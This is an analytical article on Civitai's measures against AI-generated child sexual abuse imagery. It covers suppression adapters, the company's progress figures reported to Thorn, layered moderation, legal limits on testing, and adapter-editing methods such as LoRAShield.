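Civitai trains several SPMs on different concepts and merges them into one "just like you would do with multiple LoRAs", according to the notes to its training files. The files cover Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Pony Diffusion, a popular community model. Civitai recommends a GPU with 20 GB of memory for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 48 GB for SDXL, and says people who follow its steps can build an SPM that works like its own.

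Merging may change how SPMs behave. With three separate SPMs, the change to a weight matrix is

ΔW = g₁b₁a₁ᵀ + g₂b₂a₂ᵀ + g₃b₃a₃ᵀ

Here a and b are the two vectors of each adapter, and g is its gate. An ordinary LoRA merger adds the three products and applies one strength to the sum, so the three gates can no longer open and close separately. If Civitai's merged adapter has no separate gates, it may suppress more strongly than the published method and cause more side effects, as SPMs without a gate did in the tests by Lyu and colleagues.

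The announcement's claim is stronger than tests of SPMs support, because the target often reappeared in those tests. Civitai's adapters have different targets and may work better, but "disable" is still too strong because the method leaves the original weights in place.

### What Civitai reported to Thorn

In April 2024, Civitai also joined a set of child-safety commitments organised by two non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human. It agreed to report its progress to Thorn, which published the results. Thorn compared each company's answers with what that company had promised but did not check whether the answers were true.

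The first *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024) describes Civitai's safeguards as of July 2024. Civitai used SPMs only on models that ran on its own servers. It restricted some models to those servers so that users could not download them to avoid the SPMs and filters. Its generator did not yet automatically scan finished images.

Nothing changed in the next three months. Civitai told Thorn that other work had taken priority, according to Portnoff's second *Three-Month Progress Report* (2024). By January 2025, the company had added image scanning and tried SPMs on one series of downloadable models, as the third report, Portnoff (2025), in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, records. The first annual report, Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, appeared in October 2025 and covers the year to April. All the totals below count from when Civitai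 joined the commitments:

| Period covered | Automatic scan of outputs | Models removed because they could produce abusive images | Of these, restored with safeguards | AI-generated abuse images found in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To July 2024 | No | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| August to October 2024 | No | Not given | Not given | More than 100 |
| November 2024 to January 2025 | Yes | 198 | 15 | 178 |
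| April 2024 to April 2025 | Yes | 282 | 15 | 191 |

The company removed 84 more models between the last two reports but restored none. It dealt with downloadable models mainly by removing them, and rarely restored one after adding safeguards. The reports don't specify which safeguards the 15 restored models received, so those safeguards may not all have been SPMs.

The largest gap was in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the many models derived from it. *Generative ML and CSAM*, a 2023 report by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff that Portnoff and Simpson cite, confirmed that these models could produce child sexual abuse material. Thorn therefore asked Civitai to either remove the downloadable versions or build safeguards into them. In April 2025, Civitai was still testing how to extend SPMs from a single series to the rest of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family.

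Extending them would mainly help people who use the file as supplied and don't want such images, since anyone else could leave out the SPM.

Civitai reported 252,511 prompts that broke its rules and 1,262,555 warnings to users by January 2025, and 338,292 prompts and 1,691,460 warnings by April. The number of warnings is exactly five times the number of prompts in both reports, so one figure was probably calculated from the other, and both should be read with caution. Civitai says warnings appear earlier in its process than confirmed violations, which would explain a higher number but not an exact multiple.

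Another total fell even though it was cumulative. In October 2024, Civitai said that it had blocked more than 400 attempts to upload models built to produce abusive images, according to Thorn (2025). The annual report puts the total since joining at 380. Civitai had changed how it tracked these attempts in the meantime. It had also said in October that it removed five to ten problematic models a month, which was too slow to bring total removals to 198 by January. It may have sped up removals or begun to count them differently.

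### Civitai since 2025

SPMs may have become less important to Civitai since these reports. In *From Regex to Real-Time* (November 2025), Civitai calls the moderation system it had at the start of the year "clever but brittle". That system included SPMs, OpenAI's service for checking prompts and a set of text patterns covering 18,000 concepts and their variations. Civitai says it has since moved to a layered system built on policy tools that it can update in real time. Updating a rule is much quicker than retraining an adapter for every family of models.

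Civitai has also invited users to help design instructions for a language model that processes prompts. On the contest page, Civitai mentions detecting content about minors but withholds examples because they are sensitive, so entrants had to work from general guidance.

The company has also faced outside pressure. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* reported in early 2026 that in May 2025 the company extended its ban on sexual deepfakes to all deepfakes of real people, and that its payment processor suspended service around the same time. Deepfake requests from before the ban, and responses to them, were still on the site.

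Thorn now reports annually, and in August 2026 its progress page still listed the October 2025 report as the latest. The published figures on Civitai's removals and SPMs therefore end in April 2025.

Other hosts may do less. In 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics audited Spaces, a Hugging Face service where users run models for others, and found that only 3% of the Spaces it examined moderated outputs at all, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) finds that sites hosting other people's models do not consistently evaluate them before making them available.

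### Why the suppressors' own effect is unknown

Suppressors are one layer among several on Civitai's generator. A keyword filter and a machine-learning model check each prompt, taking the user's earlier prompts into account. Another model scans the finished image for signs of minors and sexual content. People review what these systems flag, and repeated attempts lead to suspension. The number of abusive images that Civitai finds therefore depends on all these layers:

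images found = N · u · c

N is the number of attempts that get past the prompt checks, u is the share of those attempts in which the model still produces the target, and c is the share of the resulting images that the scan and the reviewers catch. Suppressors are meant to lower u, but only the product N × u × c, the number of target images caught, is known.

If c is 0.75, Civitai's total of 191 means the generator produced about 255 abusive images. The model would then have produced the target in half of the attempts that got past the prompt checks if there were 510 of them, but in only one in a thousand if there were 255,000. Measuring a suppressor's effect requires the value of u both with and without it, because some attempts would fail even without a suppressor.

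The value of c is also uncertain. Civitai puts the accuracy of its image detectors at 75% to 80%, but overall accuracy doesn't measure how many abusive images a detector misses. Automatic scanning of outputs began between the second and third reports, so the earlier totals can't be compared with the later ones. People also don't always agree on which images count as abusive. Civitai told Thorn that it had trouble writing consistent rules for stylised and anime pictures of children, and that senior moderators decide the difficult cases.

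Switching off a suppressor for a random group of users to measure its effect would mean deliberately allowing more abusive images. Laboratory testing is also restricted, because producing such an image is a crime in many countries, even as a test. Meta told Thorn that US federal law forbids creating or attempting to create this material, even to test or train a safety system, which limits how thoroughly it can test its models.

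Companies can still do some testing. Google reported writing more than 19,000 adversarial prompts about child safety, for text, images and other formats, and evaluating over 700,000 responses in 2024, as far as the law allowed. But the law is unclear on images and video. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (Portnoff, 2025) lists this ambiguity among the obstacles to assessing models, along with a lack of standard test sets and methods that work at scale. Thorn wants formal partnerships between governments and companies so that testers can do this work lawfully.

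Civitai has considered checking new uploads by running each model on isolated processors with a fixed set of prompts and scanning the output. It told Thorn that it lacked the hardware to do this for every model. More hardware would not resolve the legal question, because a test may identify a dangerous model by generating an illegal image.

Individual uploaders face the same difficulty. According to *AIGen Safeguard Tool*, a project by one uploader, Civitai asks them to make sure a model doesn't tend to produce photorealistic images of minors or show minors in inappropriate settings. A hobbyist is less able than Meta to judge which tests are legal.

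### Testing with stand-in concepts

Researchers can test a suppressor on a harmless concept that resembles the real target in relevant ways, such as the child wearing glasses that Creţu and colleagues used. Anyone can then count the failures, publish the pictures and repeat the experiment.

A failure on the stand-in is more informative than a success. If a method can't stop a model from generating children wearing glasses, there is little reason to trust it with a more serious combination. Even if it succeeds, the real target might be harder to suppress, perhaps because people describe it in more ways or because the training data contained more examples of it. People also try much harder to get around a safeguard when they want what it blocks.

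The choice of stand-in therefore matters a great deal. *AIGen Safeguard Tool* learns embeddings that should stop a model from drawing whatever is specific to a list of unwanted prompts. Its developer tested it with LTX 2, a recent video model, and supplies an altered text encoder that suppresses pizza. Pizza is a good test of the mechanism, but it is a single object with a distinctive look and a common name. Suppressing a broad combination of concepts is much harder, because the model should still be able to draw each concept on its own.

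Part of Civitai's approach could be tested without a stand-in, because "safe_neg" is meant to keep minors out of pictures and most pictures of children are harmless. A tester could prompt for playgrounds and birthday parties, with and without the embedding, and count how often children appear. If children still appeared in half the pictures with the embedding, it would be too weak to rely on. If they disappeared, the test would show that the embedding can work, though its effect might differ on the mature prompts for which Civitai uses it.

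### When a low failure rate is still too high

Kale and colleagues (2026) discuss suppressing child sexual abuse imagery as a problem of "robust unlearning" and hold that approximate erasure is not enough. Removing 99% of imitations might satisfy everyone when the target is a painter's style, but each image of child sexual abuse is a crime and may depict a real child.

Civitai's filters had detected 338,292 prompts for such material by April 2025. A suppressor that failed on 0.1% of that many attempts would let through about 338 images. Tests with a few hundred prompts can't establish a rate that low. Even if a suppressor blocked all 1,000 attempts in a test, its true failure rate could still be up to about 0.3%, which would let through around 1,000 images at Civitai's volume.

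An imperfect suppressor can still be useful behind other safeguards. If a prompt filter misses 1% of attempts and a suppressor fails on 10%, then 0.1% get through both, assuming that prompts that pass the filter are no more likely than others to defeat the suppressor. That assumption is doubtful for "safe_neg" and for a gated SPM, because both respond to the wording of the prompt, as the filter does. A scan of the finished image is more independent because it doesn't rely on the wording.

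A stricter standard would require that the model be unable to produce the target under any input or after further training. No erasure method described so far meets it. Kale and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest for open-weight models, where users can change the suppressor and it may be the only safeguard.

### Editing the adapters that users share

SPMs act on a base model, but many of the problems on a hosting platform come from adapters that users add to it. Biometric Update reports that researchers at Stanford and Indiana University studied the requests that Civitai's users post for others to fulfil. Most requests, and 86% of those for deepfakes, asked for LoRAs rather than finished images. An adapter that is harmless in itself, such as one that teaches a model someone's face with their consent, can also become harmful when another user combines it with a different concept.

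*LoRAShield* (2025) edits an adapter before the platform shares it. The edited adapter is meant to still draw its subject in ordinary scenes but fail when a prompt combines the subject with an unwanted concept. The edit doesn't require the creator's training pictures, which a platform may not have. The method also trains against varied wordings and prompts designed to defeat it, to make the edit harder to evade. In the paper's reported tests, it blocked unwanted combinations while preserving the adapter's normal use.

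This suits a platform better than editing every base model, because the platform handles each adapter once, at upload. It could also protect people who share an adapter of their own face and want to limit how others use it. But the platform has to decide in advance which combinations to block, and the edit can't affect copies that people downloaded earlier or stop someone with photographs of the same person from training a new adapter.
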